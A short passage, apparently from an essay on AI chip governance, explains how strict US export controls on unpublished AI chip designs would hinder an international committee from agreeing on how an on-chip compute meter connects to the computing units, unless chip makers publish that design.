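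These exceptions mostly concern technology under light controls. The unpublished design of an advanced AI chip is under some of the strictest controls, so an Nvidia engineer probably couldn't explain to a Chinese colleague exactly how a meter connects to the computing units, which is what a committee most needs to agree on. US export controls generally don't apply to public information, so a committee that worked only from published designs could discuss them with everyone present. But a chip maker would first have to be willing to publish how the meter connects to the computing units.
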